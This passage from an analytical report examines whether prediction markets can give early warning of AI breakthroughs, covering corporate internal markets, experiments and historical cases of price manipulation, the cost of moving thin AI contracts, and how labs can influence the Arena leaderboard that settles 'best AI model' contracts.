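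The prizes were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on a raffle in which successful traders got more tickets, Ford gave away a few $100 gift cards, and Koch only publicised the names of its best traders. As on Manifold, small rewards were enough to motivate people who risked little by trading.

Koch's record is the best evidence that a small group of traders can produce accurate prices. Its markets averaged fewer than ten trades each, yet their prices showed almost no consistent bias. However, 96 percent of the markets concerned outside events such as inflation, commodity prices and elections. Its traders were well informed from public sources, and few could have known an answer in advance.

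### Employees who bet on their own projects

Google's markets are closer to the situation inside an AI lab, because in many of them traders bet on whether the company would meet its own goals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew which projects each trader worked on. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades. They were more likely than others to bet on success, and they made no consistent profit. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and did better.

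Optimism was strongest about deadlines. Contracts that paid if a project finished on time were overpriced by roughly 24 cents on a one-dollar scale. Employees may have wanted to impress their managers, or they may really have believed in their projects. Mood seems to explain some of the optimism, because prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher around days when Google's shares rose by 2 percent. New employees were especially optimistic.

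Ford's staff made a similar mistake when they bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. They paid too much for features that had only mixed support among employees and that apparently never reached the required score. Those markets ran for about two weeks, so traders had little time to learn. At Google and in Ford's sales markets, the biases had largely disappeared by the end of the study, as experienced traders bet against them and unsuccessful ones stopped trading.

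An insider does not always know the answer. A researcher who has seen a finished proof does, but one who bets that her team's model will reach some standard by June is forecasting the outcome of her own work, and the Google evidence suggests that such forecasts are often too hopeful. An outsider who learned that the bettor worked on the project would have some reason to discount the bet.

Colleagues also influence one another. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike. Twelve employees from one corridor may therefore contribute far fewer than twelve independent opinions.

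### Volume and accuracy on Polymarket and Kalshi

Researchers usually judge a prediction market's accuracy by its Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Suppose a contract trades at 35 cents, which implies a 35 percent chance. The score is 0.35 squared, or about 0.12, if the event does not happen, and 0.65 squared, or about 0.42, if it does. Researchers average the scores over many questions. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

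In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch used this score to test whether heavier trading makes prices more accurate. He started with about 194,000 Polymarket and Kalshi markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. Removing sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other subjects he considered useless to the public left 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He checked prices 90, 30 and 7 days before settlement.

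Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggested that the busiest short-term markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, and that experts take time to arrive. A few people trading thousands of dollars each can also give a market high volume without adding much knowledge.

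The last explanation fits the finding that only about 3 percent of Polymarket accounts showed skill. Extra volume makes a price more accurate if it brings in skilled traders or gives them more to win. A count of traders would help separate these effects, but the analysis measured volume only in dollars. It also couldn't compare the real-money sites with Manifold or Metaculus, because too few of their questions overlapped.

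Many AI release contracts last less than 90 days, so an official can't assume that the price of one with $1 million of trading is more accurate than the price of one with $50,000. Prices on the potentially useful questions also stopped becoming more accurate in early 2025, even as betting on sports and cryptocurrency grew enormously.

### Why companies closed their markets

Managers could close a market even if its forecasts were good. Cowgill, who helped create Google's first internal market, and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure.

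They suggest several reasons. An executive whose project is going badly may prefer that nobody measures its chances before the launch. If she already knows about the problem, the people who learn from the market are mainly her staff, and they may work less hard once they expect to fail. A price that reveals an important failure could also count as inside information about the company's shares, which would force the company to restrict its employees' trading or warn investors early.

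Google avoided that legal problem by leaving out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. It also left out projects too confidential to share with all employees. Its markets still covered more than 60 percent of its quarterly goals, but an AI lab that followed the same policy would probably exclude questions about the abilities of its unreleased models.

Some managers did respond well to bad news. Google had failed for six quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". He said Google had changed its plans for the role, and the company filled the post that quarter.

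The founder of FutureSearch, who built Google's current internal market in 2020 and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, gives a different explanation for the limited influence of forecasts. He thinks the main problem is that too few people want to use them. He points out that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. People making a decision also want to know why something is likely and what they could do about it, and a price doesn't provide either. He now sells AI forecasts as an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits the experience of companies that dropped accurate markets.

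The two explanations imply different problems for an early warning. If managers dislike what a market reveals, a lab is unlikely to run one on its most alarming results. If nobody needs the forecasts, a public market could give a correct warning and still have no effect, unless some agency had decided beforehand what it would do if the price rose.

### A dozen informed traders and a rare event

A dozen traders can produce a useful price if they have relevant knowledge, permission to trade and practice with similar questions. If several of them know the answer, the price can reach it almost at once. Nearly all of this evidence comes from recurring events, such as monthly sales, weekly car orders and repeated draws in an experiment, so traders could learn from their mistakes and researchers could check hundreds of forecasts.

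A capability jump offers neither opportunity, and the Brier score is a poor guide to accuracy on such rare events. Suppose traders price ten possible breakthroughs at 2 cents each when the true chance of each is 10 percent. If the breakthroughs are independent, there is a 35 percent chance that none happens. The market would then have a nearly perfect score of 0.0004, even though its prices were a fifth of the true chances. A forecaster who correctly said 10 percent each time would score 0.01, which is 25 times worse.

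Even if one breakthrough does happen, the market scores 0.096 and the better forecaster scores 0.090. Someone comparing their records would have almost no basis for preferring the forecaster, who was right.

Thin markets may also be least accurate just before a surprise. The FutureSearch founder found that a subject usually has to be big news before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price, so he thinks Polymarket and Kalshi can monitor known risks but not detect new ones. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly contracts on the COVID-19 pandemic, which averaged only $8,000 in trading each. One asked whether Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders put the chance at 3 percent, but it did.

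One miss doesn't show that the price was unreasonable, since about three in every hundred contracts correctly priced at 3 cents should pay out. Testing whether such prices are generally too low would take hundreds of comparable questions, and there have not been hundreds of comparable AI breakthroughs.

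## Attempts to push prices, and how long the effects last

In a thin market, a trader with no inside information can move the price as easily as an insider. The longer other traders take to reverse such a move, the less useful the price is as a warning. If false jumps always vanished within an hour, an official could wait a day before taking a jump seriously.

### Random bets in 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long false price jumps last, using 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. Many of the questions concerned elections, wars, or AI and the speed of its development. The economists randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone.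 They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The markets had 27 traders on average and at least 10 each. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where the push would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2 at the rate for charitable donations. They made only one bet in each market, so any correction had to come from other people.

The bets created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. Without the bets, the averages should have been about the same, since markets were randomly assigned to the groups.

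| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the push that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

By the sixtieth day, 46 of the markets had resolved. In the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points, so more than half of the effect of a push that carried no information remained after two months. Nobody could have spotted this on a single market's chart, because other causes typically moved a price by more than 10 points over the same period, judging by the reported standard errors.

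Traders corrected the price faster in some markets than in others. The next table gives the share of the push that had faded after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Same question on Metaculus (yes or no) | 47% | 23% |

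Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But all five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders, 63 percent of the push remained after a week.

Manifold traders were betting for charity and status, so real money might have made them more careful. Rasooly and Rozzi checked this in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. This time they moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect shrank faster than in the main experiment but had not disappeared after six days. But among markets with trades in the previous day, 43 percent of the effect faded in the dollar markets and 51 percent in the play-money ones. There is therefore little sign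 that money made traders quicker to correct a false price. Manifold closed the dollar markets in February 2025.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger of manipulation, because a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the size of her bets. They did not test much larger pushes, which might fade faster because other traders would find the new price less plausible.

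### Why prices came only part of the way back

Their explanation is a model in which traders disagree about the chance of an event, dislike risk and have limited money. When an outsider pushes the price up, some holders of Yes shares now think them too expensive and sell, and people who already doubted the event buy more No shares. Both reactions lower the price, but each trader stops when the next share would add too much risk.

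The basic simulation has eleven traders with 100 units of money each, and their estimates are spaced evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An outsider raises the price from 50 to 55 percent, which costs about 106 units, slightly more than any one trader owns. The price then falls only about 40 percent of the way back toward 50, however long the simulation runs. When more traders are added, they have more money in total to trade against the push, and the price falls back further.

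Traders may also learn from the price. The model represents this by letting each of them revise her estimate:

new estimate = w × market price + (1 − w) × old estimate

Here w is the weight a trader puts on the market price when she forms her own estimate. If w is zero, she ignores the price, and if w is one, she adopts whatever price the manipulator has set, so the price does not revert. A Metaculus forecast gives traders a reason to put less weight on the market price, which may be why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus.

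An older experiment seemed to show that markets resist manipulation by false bets. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and then cancelled them. The bets visibly changed the odds but drew almost no extra money to the chosen horses overall. Some bettors apparently read the large bets as information and others did not, and their reactions roughly offset each other.

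Camerer withdrew his money after about twelve minutes, so the odds would have returned to normal even if nobody had corrected them. His result shows that, on balance, bettors did not copy a large bet. It is weaker evidence of how they treat a false price when the manipulator leaves her money in. Racing bettors also see similar contests every day and probably agree roughly on fair odds. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices are harder to move when traders agree, and traders have much less evidence when they price an AI breakthrough.

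### The argument that manipulators improve prices

Robin Hanson has argued since 2004 that manipulators should make prices more accurate. The formal version, by Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, adds to Kyle's model a trader who wants the price to be near some target and will lose money to get it there. The argument has five premises:

1. A manipulator trades to move the price, so on average she buys too dear or sells too cheap.
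2. Other traders know that manipulators may be present, but not which way or how hard any of them is pushing. They allow for the average push.
3. Somebody else knows the right price better, or can find it out with some effort.
4. That person is free to trade.
5. She has enough money, and little enough fear of losing it, to keep trading until the price is right.

If all five conditions hold, a manipulator is a noise trader, and informed traders profit from the manipulator's losses. In Kyle's model, the insider already has her information, so extra noise doesn't make the price more accurate. Hanson and Oprea let traders work to acquire information, so larger potential profits lead to more research, which can make the price more accurate on average.

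Hanson's claim is about the average over everything that manipulators might want and everything that traders might know. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, he accepts that a particular manipulator can move a particular price if others think she might know something. The average is reassuring to someone who consults hundreds of markets, but less so to an official who watches one contract on one dangerous capability and needs that price to be right.

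Laboratory tests have given mixed results. Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median price, and Hanson reports that this did not make prices less accurate. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* describes a related experiment in which Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Prices helped, although they reflected only part of what the traders knew. Traders who had a stake in the outsiders' forecasts did try to manipulate the price, but Hanson counts this experiment as further support for his view.

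In later experiments, manipulators made prices less accurate. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that the market with the median-price bonus failed to pool all its traders' information even without manipulators, so it is a poor test of whether manipulators can prevent a market from doing so. They built a market that pooled information better. Eight traders exchanged contracts on three possible states, and each trader learned that one of the two false states was false. Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in more than 90 percent of markets. In other rounds, two of the eight traders could earn a large bonus if observers acted on a state that those two knew to be false. This share fell to 75 percent when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and to 68 percent when the others only suspected it.

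Manipulators did more harm in an experiment reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). According to Choo and colleagues' summary, prices became completely uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters who relied on them did worse than if they had guessed. Deck and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, so it shows that well-funded manipulators can make a market's prices uninformative, but not that they usually do.

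### When nobody can correct the price

For a secret inside a lab, effort may not buy the missing fact. Say a stranger pushes a contract on an unpublished test result from 10 cents to 30. An outside analyst can read everything the lab has published and still not know whether the buyer works there. If 10 percent was right, she gains 20 cents a share on average by buying No at 70 cents. But if two in every nine such buyers are insiders who know that the event will happen, 30 cents is the correct price:

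(2/9 × 100%) + (7/9 × 10%) = 30%

If only one buyer in twenty is an insider, the correct price is 14.5 cents. More manipulators therefore make it harder for a real insider to move the price, because other traders have more reason to dismiss her. A reader of Hanson's post raised this problem by asking how an insider could prove that she was not a manipulator. The Manifold users who kept buying No before the extinction statement acted as if someone were manipulating the market, though no one was, and they held the price near 50 percent for days.

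The people best placed to correct a false alarm are often barred from trading on it. Staff at a lab would know at once that a rumoured breakthrough had not happened, and could make money by buying No. But OpenAI's ban on betting with confidential information, and Kalshi's similar rule for its Millennium Prize contract, prohibit these corrective trades as well as trades that would leak real news. The law against manipulation covers an outsider who starts a false alarm, but it can be enforced only after investigators notice and identify her.

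Informed traders can also run short of money, sometimes because the exchange limits how much they can bet. PredictIt, an American site for political betting, capped each trader at $850. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares its prices with other forecasts from the last month of the 2024 presidential election. Donald Trump's average chance of winning was 53 percent on PredictIt, 57 to 60 percent on exchanges without the cap, and 50 or 51 percent in forecasting models based on polls. The paper's explanation is that the cap stops traders who care only about profit from holding enough of the market to set its price. On Kalshi, such traders account for most of the volume and outweigh people who bet on the party they support. Trump won, so the higher forecasts scored better, but one election isn't enough to show that they were better founded.

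Even a rich trader may not bother to correct a small distortion. If someone pushes a one-year contract from 2 cents to 5, an official who reads the price sees a danger that has more than doubled. A trader who is sure that 2 percent is right can pay 95 cents for a No share worth 98 cents on average, but that returns only about 3 percent for a year's wait, with a small risk of losing everything.

### Attempts on American elections

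Hanson's premises fit large election markets much better, and prices there have often recovered quickly. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) examined trading records from TradeSports, an online exchange that handled more than $15 million in trades on the 2004 presidential race. On 15 October, one trader spent about $20,000 on a burst of sales, and the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, its effect on the price was no longer statistically detectable. When a smaller attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

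Rhode and Strumpf had also made random investments of their own in the Iowa market in 2000, amounting to about 2 percent of its volume, and prices typically recovered within hours. Anyone could check the polls and see that nothing justified the moves. But Rhode and Strumpf don't call the October attack a failure, because it got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

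In 2012 a trader on the exchange Intrade held a price in place for hours. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed every trade in Intrade's presidential market, which had 6,300 accounts. On the afternoon of Election Day, the trader had standing bids for more than 40,000 contracts on Mitt Romney at 28 to 30 percent, and offers to sell more than 35,000 on Barack Obama at 70 to 71 percent. These orders put a floor under Romney's price and a ceiling over Obama's. Obama's price hardly moved on Intrade while it was rising on Betfair, a larger betting exchange.

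Buying through the orders that capped Obama's price on Intrade would have taken more than $100,000, and traders could not send new money to the exchange at short notice. One account had placed most of those orders, and it spent over $375,000 to hold the price for 90 minutes that evening. When it stopped at about nine o'clock, Obama's price quickly jumped to the level on Betfair. The account lost $6.9 million over the whole campaign.

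Rothschild and Sethi could not establish the trader's motive. Someone who really expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, though Americans found that site harder to use. Hedging against a rise in share prices made little sense, because the stock market was not responding to the race as it had in 2004. They think it more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout, but doubt that it worked, since people noticed the strange order book at the time and could compare the two exchanges.

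Before the 2024 election, a French trader bet so heavily on Trump on Polymarket that the Wall Street Journal wrote of "a mystery $30 million wave of pro-Trump bets". He was trading on information rather than trying to push the price. He had commissioned his own polls, which suggested to him that the public ones understated Trump's support. His bets moved the price towards the eventual outcome, and he won. But his trading record looked like the Romney bettor's, because both bought one side heavily for weeks and held on to the end.

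### What it would cost to move an AI contract

Moving a thinly traded AI contract takes far less than the Romney bettor spent. Manifold's market maker holds a stock of Yes shares and a stock of No shares, and sets prices so that the product of the two stays constant. If K is the square root of that product, raising the price from p to q costs

K × ( √(q/(1−q)) − √(p/(1−p)) ).

In the dollar markets, Rasooly and Rozzi spent $15.72 on average to push a price by 4 points. If the typical market stood near 50 percent, pushing the price from 50 to 70 percent would have cost about $100. The manipulator would get about 164 shares for that money, so if the fair chance was 50 percent, she could expect to lose only about $17. If other traders undid a quarter of the push within a week, restoring it would cost about $31 more.

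Two real-money contracts from the earlier sections allow rougher estimates of how much money it takes to move a price. Polymarket's contract on an AI gold medal at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad had $1,596 of liquidity and a price of 82 cents. If that figure counts the money behind all the standing orders, and all of them were bids for Yes at 62 cents or more, a trader could have pushed the price down to 62 cents by spending at most about $1,000 on No. The price of Kalshi's contract on a Millennium Prize before 2035 jumped from 49 to 74 cents in a day, when people had traded only about 5,500 contracts in total. Even if all of those trades happened during the jump, at the highest price, the buyers spent no more than about $4,100.

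| Market | Price move | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dollar market on Manifold | 10 to 30 cents | $60 |
| Typical dollar market on Manifold | 50 to 70 cents | $100 |
| Hanson's market maker with b = 1,000 | 10 to 30 cents | $250 |
| Polymarket, AI gold medal in 2026 | 82 to 62 cents | at most $1,000 |
| Kalshi, Millennium Prize before 2035 | 49 to 74 cents | at most $4,100 |

These figures could be off by a factor of a few, since the depth of an order book can change from hour to hour. Prices in the busiest contracts on model launches, which have millions of dollars of trading, would cost much more to move. But thin trading is common on both exchanges. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, reported that orders have an outsize effect on prices even in contracts on financial events, which professional traders understand well.

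### False alarm and false calm

In 2003 the American government planned a market on political and military events in the Middle East, but cancelled it after a public outcry. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulators could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Some critics feared that terrorists would place bets to draw attention away from their real targets, although the planned market would not have taken bets on the place or time of an attack.

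Several kinds of people could gain from a false alarm about AI. A campaigner for stricter rules might want a frightening number to quote. A company about to raise money might want traders to think its next model is extraordinary, and someone betting against a rival's shares could use the same price to unsettle investors. Others might want to buy cheaply, start a rush and sell to the people who follow. Services that track suspected insiders make this easier because they have publicized the signs they look for. A manipulator can open a new wallet, make one large bet shortly before a deadline and wait for the services' customers to copy it.

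Some traders tamper with the measurement that settles a contract to win their bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies this in bets on cryptocurrency prices. But a person who only wants to mislead the public doesn't need to win, and can accept her losses in exchange for publicity. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) notes that moving a market price "carries a posted dollar cost", so she can also work out her budget in advance.

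A misleadingly low price on a breakthrough would benefit a government hiding its own programme, a lab that wanted to avoid an inspection, or that lab's investors. If no insider is buying, they don't need to do anything, because the price of an unlikely breakthrough is already low. Holding the price down against someone who knows the truth is more expensive. If an employee spends $2,000 on Yes shares at 10 cents, whoever wants to keep the price there must sell her 20,000 shares and put up $18,000, which they lose when the event happens. That would deter most private traders, but it is a small sum for an AI company or a state.

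The best protection against manipulation in these studies is a second venue with the same question. Comparing prices across venues exposed the distortion on Intrade, and prices on Manifold seemed to recover faster where Metaculus had a forecast. Waiting to see whether a jump lasts is less useful, because much of the artificial price change that Rasooly and Rozzi caused remained two months later. Many AI contracts have no close match elsewhere, and contracts that look the same may have different settlement rules, as they did for the 2025 Olympiad.

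Officials who know that traders may try to manipulate prices may stop trusting accurate prices too. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, four observers watched the prices and then voted on what to do. When they knew only that manipulators might be present, and none were, prices were as reliable as ever, but the observers followed them so reluctantly that they gave up 37 percent of what they could have gained. When manipulators were trading, the observers earned less than they would have by ignoring the market.

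## Markets on the best AI model, and control of the score that settles them

Contracts on which company has the best AI model are vulnerable to manipulation of the result, because they settle on a public ranking that the companies are trying to climb. A trader who can change the result profits when the contract settles, while one who only pushes the price usually loses money.

The ranking comes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe it, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena converts the votes into scores similar to those of chess players. If one model leads another by d points, it should win about this share of their contests:

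1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of the time, and a 4-point lead means winning 50.6 percent.

### What the contracts pay on

Polymarket's contract for August 2025 had $7.5 million of trading across 12 outcomes, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. It paid out on the company whose model had the highest score, with "style control" off, at noon Eastern time on 31 August. Style control is a statistical adjustment that reduces the advantage a model gets from long or heavily formatted answers, so turning it off can change which model ranks first.

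On Polymarket, if two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically won, which favoured Google over OpenAI and xAI. On Kalshi, a tie counted as a No, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). On 28 August, Google's chance of having the best model at the end of the year was 66 percent on Polymarket and 58 percent on Kalshi. The tie rules may explain part of that difference.

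A year later Polymarket also had contracts on individual models. The rules of *Best AI model on August 31?* order models by their Arena rank, breaking ties by unrounded score and then alphabetically. They exclude any model Arena has marked "AutoEval" and count any model the contract doesn't list as "Other". Before anyone had traded, the site displayed chances of 49, 48, 26 and 26 percent for the four outcomes, which add up to 149 percent.

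Trading on such contracts could be very thin. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?*, people had traded about $3,200, and two versions of Claude Opus 5 had a combined price of 87 cents. But IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's regular report on Arena, ranked Claude Fable 5 first that week and had neither version of Opus 5 in the top three. Fable 5 would have counted as "Other", which cost 11 cents. The ranking under the contract's style setting may have been different from the one in the report.

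### The night GPT-5 came out

On the night GPT-5 launched, 7 August 2025, OpenAI's price in the August contract fell from 75 percent to 14 percent within an hour, according to *GPT-5*, Marcus's critical review of the launch. Only one company could win, so Google's price can't have been much above 25 percent before the fall.

*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes a bet that fits that estimate. Foster McCoy, a day trader, put $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be the best AI that month and made $10,000 in a few hours. If the $10,000 was profit, he paid at most 31 cents a share, because a share pays out no more than a dollar. If he paid 25 cents, he sold at about 81 cents.

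| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the fall | 75% | about 25% at most |
| An hour later | 14% | about 86% at most |
| Settlement, 31 August | 0% | 100% |

The settlement rule explains the speed of the fall in OpenAI's price better than the disappointment with GPT-5 that Marcus sees in it. McCoy had noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog attributed Gemini's lead on Polymarket to the scores with style control off, which apparently put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5, the leader with style control on. A trader needed only the contract's rules and a public web page to see that OpenAI's price was too high.

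Arena's staff, and anyone at OpenAI who received the results, could have known this before the launch. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena at the time published the score of a model it had tested before release once the model had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. If GPT-5 had a score on launch night, most of the votes behind it must have been cast before the launch.

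Insiders could have bought No on OpenAI for about 25 cents and collected a dollar. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists one account that paid an average of 27 cents for No, but its owner may have read the rules rather than had inside knowledge. If insiders traded on the score, they didn't trade enough to keep OpenAI's price below 75 percent.

Hype more likely explains that price. Before the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted an image from a Star Wars film that drew almost six million views. Some buyers may also have seen GPT-5 at the top of the adjusted ranking and bought without checking the contract's settlement rule. Even OpenAI employees could have made this mistake if they knew the model did well on internal tests but didn't know the rule.

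The price may also have been a reasonable guess by outsiders for part of that time, since new flagship models often do well on Arena. But it didn't reflect a score that some people could already have seen, so it is poor evidence that insiders' knowledge reaches the market.

### What a rank says about capability

Arena measures which answers people prefer. That is worth knowing for everyday uses of a chatbot, but users can't easily judge a long proof or a plan for a cyberattack, and most never ask for one. Older models sometimes outrank their successors. In mid-November 2026, IT之家 reported that Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 27th, well behind Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

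A week later, just after Anthropic had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its new Claude Fable 5.2 entered Arena's ranking in seventh place, level on points with Opus 4.6, while Google's models held the top three places (IT之家, 23 November). The ranking did not include the unreleased model behind the proof, so an employee who had learned of the proof and bet on Anthropic to have the best model that month would probably have lost her money.

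Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one example, users preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If those votes were typical and Surge's judgements were right, Arena votes would be no more reliable than coin tosses. The figure may also reflect which votes were checked, or a difference in taste between Surge's reviewers and Arena's users.

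A contract on first place also pays all or nothing, however small the difference in score. In the ranking of 7 September, Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points with an error margin of 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 with a margin of 4. If these are 95 percent margins and the errors are independent, there is about a 27 percent chance that users prefer Opus 4.6. Neither lab could have known beforehand which of two such similar models would be ahead at noon on a given day.

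Traders can also bet on the score itself. In 2026 they bet about $480,000 on the score at which Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's ranking. The final prices listed by Struct imply a score of at least 1530 but below 1540. A set of contracts like this is more informative than a bet on first place because it shows how strong traders expect the model to be, even if a rival is stronger. However, the price of the contract for at least 1530 had already reached 97 percent by the time people had traded $59,200 on it. Nearly half of that contract's volume came later, when there was little left to learn.

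### Choosing when to release

The simplest way for a company to affect the result is to choose when it releases a model. Arena adds a new model to the official ranking only after the model has collected enough votes, so one released on the last day of the month may miss the deadline. A lab with a stronger model in reserve can take first place by releasing it earlier, or let a rival win by waiting. An employee with a say in the date could therefore decide the result of her own bet.

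This power remains when a leaderboard scores models on marked answers instead of votes. A Kalshi contract described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰* (2026) pays on the company with the highest average coding score on LiveBench, a test that periodically rewrites its questions to stop models memorising the answers. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best model, and Anthropic's price was close to 60 cents. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic only a 35 percent chance of winning and OpenAI 36.7 percent. Seven of the eight said the largest uncertainty was that OpenAI had not yet released a coding version of its latest series.

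People at OpenAI presumably knew more than the panel about whether such a version was coming, so this contract was partly another bet on a release date. A government can also change the outcome. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, three days after announcing it. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with new safety filters.

### Testing many versions in private

A lab can also try several versions of a model on Arena under false names before deciding which to release. Singh and colleagues examined two million contests involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also used private testing extensively. Labs did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller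 AI company whose models Arena also ranks.

Private testing can raise a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good versions and each receives 2,000 votes. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 8 points, so the best of the ten would appear about 12 points better than it is. With 27 versions, the expected boost is about 16 points.

Arena objected to a simulation in the paper that showed a 100-point gain from testing 20 versions. In its reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argued that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the real effect was about ten times smaller. It also pointed out that new votes soon reduce a boost that came from luck. In the example with ten versions, another 2,000 votes would cut the 12-point boost to about 6 points, and by 27,000 votes, roughly the number Fable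 5 had in September 2026, less than one point would remain.

Both sides can be right for their own purposes. Ten points hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but they are several times the gap between the top two models in September. A contract that settles soon after a launch could pay out based on the part of a score that is due to luck.

In response to the criticism, Arena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Polymarket's August 2026 rules exclude models marked "AutoEval" but not those with provisional scores. A Google model with a preliminary score was already eighth in the 7 September ranking.

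The second way to gain is to find a version that users really prefer. New votes don't remove this advantage, because it isn't luck. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added Meta's public version and tightened its policy. It has also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this misses the main problem, because a company can still test dozens of versions, release the most popular and leave the other scores unpublished.

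Labs can also train on what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7 percent. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering ordinary requests, but a company could rise in the ranking this way without improving its model at science or programming.

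### The voters and the referee

Arena hides the models' names to keep voters from favouring one company. But a voter may still recognise a model from its answers, and a company has many employees and admirers who could vote. Someone with a large bet would have a further reason to skew the vote. Only a point or two separates the leaders, so even a small bias could decide the winner.

Arena has more influence over the scores than any voter, because it decides how often each model appears, which models to remove and how to calculate the scores. Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models named only 47. They argued that such removals can make the remaining scores less reliable. There is no sign that Arena made these choices to affect a bet, but its staff could see their consequences before traders did.

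Arena also has a growing business selling evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The customers include the developers whose models Arena ranks, according to IT之家. These sales give Arena a reason to please those developers, though a reputation for favouring some of them would damage its business.

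For a large lab, the publicity from first place is worth far more than any winnings from a contract with a few million dollars of trading. Large labs therefore have a strong reason to influence the ranking even if they don't bet. An employee, a contractor or an outside voter with no stake in the publicity is more likely to influence it to win a bet.

### Bitcoin contracts that traders could push

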